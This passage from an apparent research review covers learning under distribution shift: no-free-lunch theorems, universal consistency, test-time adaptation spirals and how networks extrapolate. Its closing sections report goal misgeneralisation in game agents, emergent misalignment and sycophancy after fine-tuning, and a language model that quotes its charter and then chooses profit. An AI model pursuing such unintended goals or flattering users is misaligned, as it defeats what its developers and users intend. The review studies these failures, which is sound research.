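So far, the support for these methods is mainly mathematical. Plaut and colleagues don't consider their 2025 algorithm ready for practical use, and Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments on the trade-off between performance and safety. A developer could test local generalisation by asking the mentor about a random sample of inputs that the agent treated as familiar, without revealing the agent's choices. A disagreement wouldn't necessarily be a failure, since the algorithm allows for many that are nearly harmless. Reviewers would have to estimate how much danger each disagreement would have added, using near misses, simulations and expert judgement. Kosoy warns that simulations can omit details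 of the physical world, so they aren't enough on their own.

Dividing the added danger by the distance to the stored case gives a lower limit on L. The largest ratio matters more than the average, because one pair of nearly identical inputs with very different dangers is enough to show the distance measure is wrong. If the largest ratio stayed low in new hospitals, with new equipment and over several years, that would be encouraging. Even then, an audit of 1,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of including a type of case that occurs once in 10,000, while the agent has a 63% chance of meeting one over 10,000 steps.

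## What can be guaranteed with no assumption about the future

Most of the policies so far depend on an assumption about the future, such as slow drift, a stable relation, a continuing pattern or a reliable mentor. Regret bounds need no such assumption, but they guarantee only performance close to that of the best predictor in the pool. A stronger guarantee would show, before any data arrive, that one way of learning is better than another, but the no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule this out.

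### Eight possible histories

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the theorems with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the results of earlier mornings. The three mornings have eight possible histories. A prediction rule needs a guess for each of the seven possible records of earlier results (one empty, two covering one morning and four covering two), so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules. The table compares two rules that both guess T on the first morning.

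| History | Wrong guesses, repeating yesterday's result | Wrong guesses, reversing yesterday's result |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 rules has an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. This is because, for any rule, exactly one history produces each of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong guesses. One pattern has no wrong guesses, three have one, three have two and one has three. If all histories are equally probable, every rule therefore has an expected error of 1/2.

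The same result holds for classification. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe a bowl, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and the training data show the correct label for six of them. The other two kinds can have four combinations of labels. Any classifier gets both labels right for one of these combinations, only one label right for two of them, and neither label right for the fourth.

### What equal weighting assumes

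Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main objection is that giving every history the same weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. After two tasty breakfasts, TTT and TTN are still equally probable, so the record contains no information about the third breakfast, and even a thousand tasty breakfasts would give no information about the next one.

Under other weightings, the rules have different expected errors. Suppose all three results come from flipping one coin, drawn from the bag of two that show 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Predicting a repeat of yesterday's result then has an expected error of 38% over the three days, compared with 62% for predicting the opposite.

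Wolpert uses the uniform weighting only as a tool for proving results about other weightings. His formula expresses a method's performance as an inner product of two lists of numbers, one describing the method and the other giving the probability of each problem. A method does well when the two lists are aligned, which the method itself cannot ensure. As many weightings favour one method as another, so he concludes that anyone who prefers a method has to justify the weighting that favours it.

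Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting weightings equally only repeats the original assumption one level up. They also ask what it would mean for the universe to assign probabilities to learning problems. In their view, Wolpert has to justify the uniform weighting before anyone needs to argue against it.

They accept a weaker theorem that requires no weighting: for any rule that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. This is easy to prove in the oatmeal example. For any rule, there is a history that contradicts each of its guesses. The rule is always wrong on that history, while a rule that predicts exactly that history is always right. So no rule that uses only data is best in every situation, but it doesn't follow that all rules are equally good.

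### Guarantees relative to a model

Many standard methods take an input besides data. Empirical risk minimisation needs a hypothesis class, and a Bayesian method needs a prior distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this input a model. It contains the user's assumptions about the problem, so they argue that a method should be judged by how well it does with whatever model it is given.

For a finite hypothesis class F and n independent examples from one source, the expected risk of empirical risk minimisation exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most

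√( ln|F| / 2n ).

With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, picking the classifier with the fewest training errors gives an expected risk within 2.6 percentage points of the lowest in the class. Picking the one with the most training errors comes equally close to the highest. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. If a developer trains m methods on half of n examples and picks the one with the fewest errors on the other half, the expected risk is within √(ln m / n) of the best method's. For 100 methods and 10,000 examples, that is 2.1 points. Anti-cross-validation, which picks the method with the most errors on the other half, approaches the worst method's risk.

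Wolpert objects that such guarantees cover errors on all inputs, including those in the training data, whereas his theorems cover only errors on unseen inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the two error measures are nearly equal in most applications. The guarantees and the theorems are compatible in any case. Suppose a coin toss decides the correct label of each of a million possible inputs. Among a million fixed classifiers, even the best is expected to score less than 0.3 percentage points above 50%, and the worst less than 0.3 points below. Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors (empirical risk minimisation) still gets close to the best, and choosing the one with the most gets close to the worst, but both are wrong about half the time. A guarantee relative to a model, here the set of classifiers, is therefore valuable only if the model contains a good predictor.

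This defence also leaves the choice of model unjustified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that although every inductive inference needs some assumption, Hume was wrong to conclude that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A doctor and a lender can each defend the particular assumptions behind their predictions. But those defences will rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this regress brings back Hume's problem.

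The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation is hard to apply to changing data because it requires independent examples from one source. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the guarantee extends to stationary processes but not much further.

### Assuming only that learning is possible

Hanneke makes a weaker assumption, that learning is possible, which anyone who sets out to learn has already made. He asks whether one method can succeed on every source of data where some method can, and he calls such a method optimistically universal.

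His theory concerns a sequence of inputs X₁, X₂, … from any random process, with correct answers Yₜ = f*(Xₜ) for some fixed but unknown function f*. A learning method is universally consistent on a process if, for every possible f*, its long-run average loss approaches zero with probability 1 as the number of labelled examples grows. The method may use any function as a predictor, so there is no hypothesis class to choose.

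Suppose each input is a number identifying an email's sender, and each sender sends only spam or only legitimate mail. Learning f* then means learning which senders are spammers. If the first sender writes half of all emails, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, a long enough training period will cover the senders of nearly all future mail. If every email comes from a new sender, the training data contain nothing about future senders, and for any method there is some f* on which it will be wrong at least half the time on average.

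Hanneke's condition captures the difference. For a set A of inputs, let μ̂(A) be the long-run share of the sequence that falls in A, or, if the share never settles, the highest level that it keeps approaching. The condition is that for every shrinking sequence of sets A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … that has no input common to all of them,

E[ μ̂(Aₖ) ] → 0 as k → ∞.

In the example, let Aₖ contain all senders numbered k or higher, so that every sender drops out of these sets as k grows. If each sender writes half as much as the one before, the share of mail from Aₖ is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which falls to zero. The share is 1 for every k if every email has a new sender. In words, the process must not keep moving into regions that it has hardly visited.

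All stationary processes meet the condition, and so do some processes whose input frequencies never converge. Hanneke describes a sequence that alternates between two inputs in blocks, each three times as long as the last. The share of each input so far swings between about a quarter and three quarters forever, but a learner that has seen one label for each input can predict all the rest.

### Frozen and self-adaptive learners

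Frozen and self-adaptive learners need the same condition. For each process that meets it, some frozen learner is universally consistent, but no learner of either kind is universally consistent on a process that fails it. Hanneke proves that if inputs vary continuously, no single frozen learner works on every process that meets the condition, and he constructs a self-adaptive learner that does.

The proof against frozen learners constructs a process whose data depend on how the learner generalizes. Suppose a region contains half of all possible inputs but supplies only a small share of the training data, and all the training examples from it have the label 0. Elsewhere the label is 1. A learner can either extend the label 0 to much of the region or treat those examples as isolated exceptions. If it treats them as exceptions, the process continues as before, and the whole region really does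 have the label 0. If it extends the label, the process switches to inputs from the whole space, almost all of which have the label 1, and continues until the sequence has grown from n inputs to n². A predictor frozen after 1,000 examples would then get more than a quarter of the next 999,000 inputs wrong. The process can repeat these steps indefinitely, on a larger scale each time.

Hanneke's self-adaptive learner escapes by using the new inputs to decide how much detail the training labels can support. It works as follows.

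1. Start with a list of finite sets of predictors, each containing the one before. Together, the sets come as close as desired to any possible f*.
2. For each pair of predictors in a set, measure how often they disagree on the training inputs and on all inputs so far. This requires no labels.
3. Use the largest set in which no pair's disagreement has grown by more than a small tolerance since training.
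4. From that set, choose a predictor with a low loss on the training examples. The score is the highest average loss over the early parts of the record, much like the one De Silva and colleagues use for forecasting.

If two predictors agree on the training inputs but often disagree on later ones, the training labels can't show which is right. The learner then uses a smaller set of predictors that the labels can distinguish. A frozen learner has to choose the level of detail before it sees the later inputs.

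Developers have to assume that learning is possible, because they can't check in advance whether the condition holds. Hanneke proves that if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can correctly determine this for every process, even as the amount of data grows without limit. For example, after 10,000 emails from the same 100 senders, all future emails could come from those senders, or every email from tomorrow on could come from a new one.

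### The online case

An online learner can succeed on more processes. In an example adapted from Hanneke, the first sender writes one email, the second two, the third four, and so on. After a million emails, a frozen or self-adaptive learner has labels for 20 senders, but almost all later mail will come from others. An online learner that remembers each sender's label makes at most one mistake per sender, so at most 20 in the first million emails.

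Hanneke showed that online learning requires a different condition. For every way of dividing the inputs into countably many regions, the number of regions that the process visits in T steps must grow more slowly than T. He couldn't prove that this condition was sufficient, or that one online method could handle every learnable process. In *Open Problem* (2021), he offered $5,000 for settling whether such a method exists and $1,000 for settling whether the condition is sufficient.

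*Universal Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2022) proved that the answer to both questions is yes when losses are bounded. The method slightly modifies the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the most similar past one. The ordinary rule fails on some learnable processes because it can rely on the same misleading example repeatedly. Suppose the input 0 has the label "no", and the inputs 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, which all have the label "yes", then arrive in that order. Each is closer to 0 than to any other earlier input, so the ordinary rule gets every one wrong. Blanchard's rule deletes an example after using it twice, so it makes two mistakes here, deletes 0, and gets the rest right.

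Much less can be learned when the loss from a single mistake has no upper limit. Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022) prove in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* that the only learnable processes are those that visit a finite number of distinct inputs, for which memorisation is enough. This fits the results on irreversible mistakes, where an agent needed a mentor or some other source of information about unfamiliar inputs.

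### The price of allowing every function

In this theory, "learning is possible" means that it is possible for every function f*, however irregular. This requirement excludes much of what people ordinarily call extrapolation. Suppose every email comes from a new sender, and the spammers are exactly the odd-numbered senders. A learner that considers only simple rules could discover this pattern. The process still fails Hanneke's conditions, because no learner could predict which new senders were spammers if the spammers were chosen at random. An optimistically universal method can therefore fail on a problem that a more specialised method would solve.

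Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, restrict f* to a chosen hypothesis class with two labels. One example is the class of cut-off rules, which answer 1 for every number at or above some threshold. For this class, every process has an online learner whose average error approaches zero, but no single learner achieves this on every process. Restricting the functions makes more processes learnable, so a universal method must succeed on more of them. Hanneke and Wang identify exactly which classes have a universal method. The assumption about f* makes it possible to learn from inputs that never repeat, but someone has to supply it, just as someone has to supply a model for Sterkenburg and Grünwald's methods.

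### Fixed targets and infinite time

Hanneke's original theorems exclude concept drift, because f* never changes. Adding the date to each input would let the target be a fixed function of input and date, but every day would then bring inputs from a region the process had never visited, which violates both conditions. Adding only whether the date is odd or even avoids this, since both kinds of day recur, but it helps only if the relation depends on that. Forecasting methods make this kind of assumption.

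In *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses*, Hanneke (2022) lets the correct answers change in any way, provided the inputs meet his first condition. His method runs exponential weights on a growing list of functions, and its average regret against every fixed function falls to zero or below. But in the earlier example where the labels reverse every day, every fixed function is wrong half the time, so the method can also be wrong half the time and still satisfy the guarantee.

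None of these results says how long success will take. The proof in Hanneke's 2022 paper does contain an explicit bound, which shows how slow the guarantee can be. After n steps, the average loss exceeds that of the best of the first n^(1/4) functions on the list by at most

19 n^(−1/4) √(ln n),

plus a term for an initial period of unknown length. Since no loss can exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing until it falls below 1, which takes about 40 million steps. By then the comparison covers only about 80 functions. The method may do much better in practice, but a developer can't use the theorem to decide whether a system will be safe next year.

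### Test-time adaptation

Hanneke noted in 2017 that few common methods kept learning from unlabelled inputs. Test-time adaptation now does this with neural networks. One approach recalculates the averages that a network uses to standardise its internal signals. Another changes the network's parameters to make its predictions on new inputs more confident.

Adaptation can help, as a simple example shows. Suppose a scanner gives each patient a score, and the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.5 for ill patients and −0.5 for healthy ones. Half the patients are ill. Flagging every patient who scores above zero as ill is wrong 31% of the time. If a new scanner adds 1 to every score, the error rate rises to 38%. Subtracting the new patients' average score brings it back to 31%, without any labels.

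The same adjustment does harm if the average has risen for another reason. Suppose the scanner stays the same but an epidemic makes 90% of patients ill, raising the average score to 0.4. Without adaptation, the error would have stayed at 31%, but subtracting this average increases it to 43%.

Systems that learn from their own predictions face a further risk, because each round of errors can influence the next. Suppose the system in the original scanner example, where half the patients are ill, also estimates how common the illness is. It flags a patient when illness is more probable than not, given the score and this estimate. After each large batch, it replaces the estimate with the share of patients it flagged in that batch. If the first estimate is 49%, slightly too low, the results are as follows.

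| Batches completed | Estimated share ill | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 31% |
| 5 | 44% | 31% |
| 10 | 21% | 41% |
| 13 | 0.2% | 50% |

A lower estimate makes the system flag fewer patients, which lowers the next estimate further. By the end, the system classifies almost everyone as healthy with high confidence. A trial that stopped after five batches would have shown almost no increase in errors.

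Returning to the original estimate every five batches would keep the error near 31% but would also discard anything useful the system had learned since the last reset. Lipton and colleagues' method for label shift avoids the spiral by using the detector's known rates of missed cases and false alarms to correct the flagged share, so the estimate here would return to 50% after one batch.

Hanneke's learner also doesn't treat its own predictions as evidence. It uses new inputs to choose how detailed a predictor to use, but takes every label from the original training data. A network that trains on its own predictions lacks this protection. Real networks adjust far more than one number, so the calculation can't be used to predict when, or whether, a particular network will collapse. It does give developers a reason to test an adaptive system on streams as long as those it will process in use,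 and to measure its errors against labels the system never receives.

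## How trained networks extrapolate by default

When nobody chooses how a network should extrapolate, its inductive bias determines how it does. That bias depends partly on the network's architecture, how its inputs are represented, and anything it learned in earlier training.

### What the training range leaves open

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, study a simple case in which all the training inputs fall within one range and the test inputs fall outside it. Suppose either of two processes could have produced the training data, and the root-mean-square difference between their outputs within the range is at most ε. A developer has n examples from one of the processes, with random noise of standard deviation σ in each output, and wants to know which process it was. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the two processes,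 any test is right with a probability of at most

Φ( √n · ε / 2σ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If ε is 0.01 and σ is 1, this limit is 56% for 1,000 examples, 69% for 10,000 and 94% for 100,000.

Two smooth processes can agree throughout the training range and differ by any amount outside it. Training loss, held-out loss and cross-validation use only data from that range, so none of them can distinguish the two processes. This result requires only one such pair, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible processes.

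The limit matters only when noise hides the difference between the candidates. As the noise approaches zero, the limit rises to 100%, so a good enough test could identify the process. A network trained in the ordinary way may still extrapolate incorrectly, as their main experiment shows.

That experiment uses the sine function without noise. Between −π and π, the sine is almost the same as the polynomial

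x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!,

and the two never differ by more than 0.007. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on the sine between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. In one version the network received x itself, and in another it received sin x and cos x. They also tested two pretrained models without changing their parameters: TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. The error is the average absolute mistake divided by the average size of the correct answer, so a system that always answers 0 scores 100%.

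| System | Input | Error from −π to π | Error from π to 3π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Network | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | x | not given | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | sin x, cos x | not given | 1.0% |

The periodic features work because x and x + 2π have the same sine and cosine. Every test input therefore has the same features as some input in the training range, and the network no longer has to extrapolate. One of the features is also the correct answer, so the experiment shows how much the form of the input matters but doesn't show that a network can find the right form by itself.

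The predictions of the network that received only x levelled off into a smooth curve that matched neither the sine nor the polynomial. When Aguilar and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data from the polynomial, its errors were almost unchanged, at 154.3% against the sine and 100.5% against the polynomial.

TimesFM did much better from x alone, probably because many of the series it had learned from repeat themselves. But its pretraining had given it an extrapolation policy that suited the sine wave and not the polynomial. When the data came from the polynomial, it continued them as a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

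Slightly wrong features can also go unnoticed. In a related test with several periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues set the frequency of the features 10% too low. The error outside the training range rose from 0.008 to 0.258, while a network without periodic features had an error of 0.554. Inside the range, the error was lower with the wrong frequency than with the right one.

### When the right features aren't enough

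Suitable features help only if the model extrapolates from them correctly. Aguilar and colleagues compared x² with 4^(x−1), which are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 but reach 100 and 262,144 at x = 10. If y = x², then log y = 2 log x, so the logarithms form a straight line. After training on noisy examples of x² between 1 and 2, linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10. TabPFN, given the same logarithms, had an error of 85.4% because its predictions stayed within the range of its training answers. Unlike sines and cosines, logarithms leave new inputs outside the training range.

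Linear regression also extrapolated better than a network on data from real planets. Under Kepler's third law, the length of a planet's year is proportional to a power of its distance from its star, so taking logarithms again gives a straight line. Aguilar and colleagues trained on 1,881 planets that orbit within half the distance from the Earth to the Sun and tested on 481 that orbit farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, compared with 60.9% for a network trained on the same logarithms and 79.0% for a network trained on the original measurements.

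For photographs, nobody can write down such a law, but knowing how the images were made can still help. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals. It ranked a tumour image above a healthy one 99.8% of the time at those hospitals but only 75.4% of the time at another hospital, which stained its samples differently. Converting every image to one standard staining, chosen without any data from the new hospital, raised the 75.4% to 98.4%. A random colour change of the same mathematical form instead lowered it to 63.1%.

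A developer who has several candidate sets of features can try to choose between them using data. In 300 trials on the sine, cross-validation picked the periodic features 81% of the time and a polynomial in the rest. Testing the candidates on a narrow strip just beyond the training range picked the periodic features every time. This works because the candidates' predictions have begun to differ in the strip, but it requires some labelled examples from the strip, and the right features have to be among the candidates.

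### Straight lines far from the data

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their weighted input when it is positive and 0 when it is negative. Each unit adds one kink to the network's output, which is otherwise made of straight pieces. For example, the three-unit network

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

agrees with x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3. It has no kinks beyond x = 2, so it continues with a slope of 5. At x = 10 it gives 44 instead of 100, and at x = 100 it gives 494 instead of 10,000.

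A larger network can have more kinks, but nothing in training pushes them into regions without data. Xu and colleagues proved in 2020 that very wide ReLU networks approach a straight line in any direction away from the origin when trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, considers the reverse case, where the training data are extremely far from the origin and the test input is close to it. A very wide two-layer network then follows a quadratic curve near the origin. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which is about test inputs far from the origin.

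Straight-line extrapolation is correct when the true relation is straight. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give the example of |x|, which a ReLU network can extend accurately to any distance if the training data cover the bend at zero. The data have to include every bend, so a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth won't reproduce the other 47, although a ReLU network could represent all fifty.

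Smoother units change how a network extrapolates, but the change can't always be predicted from the shape of a single unit. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on x² between −3 and 3 using three kinds of unit, including ReLU and sigmoid. The ReLU network should continue at roughly the slope it had at the edge, along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because sigmoid units have an upper and a lower limit.

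The third network used GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The network's output grew in both directions, although a single GELU unit grows in only one and falls to zero in the other. Units with positive input weights grow to the right and units with negative ones grow to the left, and fitting x² usually takes both kinds. Of the network's 64 units, 34 grew to the right and 30 to the left. At x = 200 the network's output was about 1,100, while the correct answer is 40,000. In a wider test, 14 of 15 GELU networks grew without limit on both sides.

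### Reverting to the best constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs and text. They found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions tended towards one constant rather than becoming wild. This constant was often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that guess gives each class a probability of 10%. For a network trained to minimise squared error, it is the average answer.

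Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets, with three losses. They tested the networks on changed data, including blurred pictures, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from patients in other countries, and reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier couldn't separate them, and 1 meant it separated them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the constant.

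The evidence from the reviews is weaker than the rest. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews the network misclassified. Networks are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction towards the constant.

A layer multiplies its input by a set of weights and adds a bias, a number that doesn't depend on the input. According to their explanation, trained weights respond strongly to the limited range of patterns common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so less of their signal passes through each layer. If each of five layers halved the signal, only about 3% would reach the end, and the biases would largely determine the output.

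Kang and colleagues checked the steps of this explanation on handwritten digits and small photographs. The signal in the later layers shrank as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. When they removed the signal near the end of the network, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant guess. They also tested networks that predict a number together with a margin of error. The margin widened on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs weren't all shrinking towards zero.

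There were exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a classifier, the signal became stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted to the constant when the pictures were blurred, but not when they contained scattered bright and dark dots. Its estimates rose as the dots increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network mistook the uneven texture for wrinkles, which would mean that an unfamiliar input can match a learned pattern by accident.

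### Building in a cautious default

If a network's output tends towards a known constant when it extrapolates, a developer can choose a loss that makes this constant lead to a safe action. Kang and colleagues did this for a classifier that could abstain. It earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward for each option and had it choose the option with the highest predicted reward.

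With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

while the reward for abstaining is always 0. A network that reverts to these averages will therefore abstain. On familiar inputs, it should answer whenever it is more than 80% sure, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.

An ordinary classifier does not default to abstaining, because naming the correct class is always the best action during training. When it reverts to the average, it guesses among the classes. In tests on four datasets, the reward predictor and the ordinary classifier earned similar rewards on familiar pictures. As the pictures became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often and earned increasingly more than the classifier, which almost never abstained.

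This approach needs no separate detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it lacks the guarantees of the abstention methods. It will probably also fail on inputs like the altered digits, where the signal grows instead of shrinking. Kang and colleagues offer it as evidence that two systems with similar scores on familiar data can behave very differently on new data because their loss functions differ. They don't consider it the best way to abstain.

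### How far the two findings conflict

Rocha and colleagues consider both findings correct in their own settings. Unlimited straight-line growth occurs in networks that have unbounded outputs and no normalisation, a step that rescales the signals in a layer. Most examples of this growth come from networks with only one or a few inputs. A classifier's probabilities can't grow without limit, and normalisation limits the signal inside a network. But normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks without it.

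The findings also concern different kinds of distance. Pixel values have fixed limits, so a sketch can be very unlike a photograph without containing larger numbers. Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of limited size, while the theorem about straight lines lets inputs grow without limit. Multiplying every pixel by ever larger numbers would eventually make a ReLU network without normalisation follow a straight line.

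The findings on confidence still conflict somewhat. A probability can't exceed 1, but it can still move far from the constant guess. Suppose the scores for two classes move apart by 0.05 for each unit of distance from the data. After 100 units the gap is 5, which the usual formula turns into a probability of 99.3% for one class. Rocha and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Kang and colleagues' networks mostly became less confident, but they tested only particular changes to the data. A developer can't tell from the architecture alone whether confidence will rise or fall.

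A constant guess is still usually wrong, and the error may be harder to notice. People will soon notice if a house-price model values a mansion at a billion dollars, but they may not if it values the mansion at the average price.

### How architectures age

The default also depends on the architecture. Holzinger and Colletti compared how quickly different networks lose accuracy on real data, using a table they call a temporal drift matrix. The cell in row i and column j gives the accuracy on period j of a network trained on all the data up to period i. Diagonal cells use held-out data from the latest training period, and cells with j greater than i use data from future periods. The decay is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the future ones.

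They built these matrices for the task of predicting students' sex from 37,921 American yearbook portraits dated 1905 to 2013. The medium and large convolutional networks, which look for the same local patterns in every part of a picture, averaged about 92.8% on the diagonal and lost about 14 points on future years. The smallest plain network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, averaged 69.3% on the diagonal and lost only 7 points.

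The convolutional networks' larger loss fits Holzinger and Colletti's finding that the most predictive features often change most, since these networks relied on small details such as those around the eyes. But they were still far more accurate on future portraits, at about 79% compared with 62% for the small plain network. They also had more accuracy to lose. Random guessing would be right about half the time, and the convolutional networks lost about 32% of their advantage over guessing, slightly less than the small plain network's 37% or so.

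The average accuracy on future years combines years soon after the training data with years many decades later. The networks' accuracies converged as the gap grew, but the convolutional networks kept their lead until the most distant years, when every network was close to guessing. A developer who retrains every few years would do better with a convolutional network.

The networks predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. Recurrent networks, which read the words in order, had the lowest error on the diagonal, but their error also increased the most, reaching about 0.82 on future reviews. The error of a simple network that ignored word order rose from 0.76 to about 0.84. The networks whose error grew faster were again slightly better on average, but their advantage disappeared far enough into the future.

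Architecture made almost no difference in sorting scientific preprints by subject, where most networks lost about 3 points. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model whose parameters stayed fixed, had the smallest decay of any model on the reviews but one of the largest on the preprints.

Size may explain some of these differences, because the smaller versions of several yearbook networks also decayed less than the larger ones. Pretraining further complicates the comparison. The pretrained models behind all the text results could already have been trained on text from the later years, which would make the drift look milder. The same may have happened in Gammell and colleagues' test on Amazon reviews.

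### Goal misgeneralisation

In all these examples, the network performs worse on new data. A system that acts can also fail by staying skilful but pursuing the wrong aim, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

In the original 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) emphasises that the reward had been correct throughout, since the agent received it only for collecting the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this kind of failure from goal misspecification, in which the developer gives the system an imperfect version of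 the intended goal.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes another case from the same research. An agent used keys to open chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was always useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected them all, although half of them had no use.

These agents faced the same difficulty as the network trained on the sine. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same behaviour on every training level, so the rewards couldn't distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the definition precise by saying that an agent trained for a goal U misgeneralises on new data if it is capable at some other goal there but does very badly at U. This separates misgeneralisation from a plain loss of skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) similarly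 scores agents trained to find cheese on both the right goal and the suspected wrong one. The agents did badly at the right goal and well at the wrong one, even though the wrong one had never earned them any reward.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will pursue. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most agents then had a second round of training, usually with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

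Training had never required these agents to choose between objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

A score difference of 1 in A's favour means a 73% chance of choosing A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did. After training on a second object, agents still valued features of the first, so the latest training goal alone didn't determine their behaviour.

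### Unintended generalisation in language models

Language models also go through several rounds of training, and narrow training can have broad effects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation alongside emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Training on good examples can also have side effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites a study in which training on various beneficial values made models more sycophantic.

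Developers can influence this default by explaining the reasons behind the examples. Anthropic trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese. One set cited affordability and the other cited pro-American values. Anthropic then fine-tuned both models identically on the cheese preferences, but each model applied the value from its own documents beyond cheese.

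In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust this kind of influence is. In their fictional setting, a model assigns ships to trade routes and can either maximise profit or follow a charter of seven rules. They trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight language model, on 190 million tokens of documents that described one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned each version on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit version chose profit 92% of the time.

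Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the other motive changed the results. The charter version now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit version chose profit 46% of the time. The charter version's change was consistent with the fine-tuning data, because profit now explained every example and the charter explained only 98%. This shows that a small amount of contrary evidence can outweigh a very large number of documents.

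The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another test, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of five of the charter's rules, so it could learn the other two only from the documents. The model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter.

In their closest parallel to the coin experiment, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a different model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The charter and profit again led to the same choice on every training task, so the rewards never favoured either. Without written reasoning, the model trained on charter documents still came to choose profit slightly more often than not. It followed the charter only 8 percentage points more often than a model trained without those documents, compared with 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning. When allowed to reason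 in writing, the model often discussed the charter, and sometimes quoted it word for word, before choosing profit.

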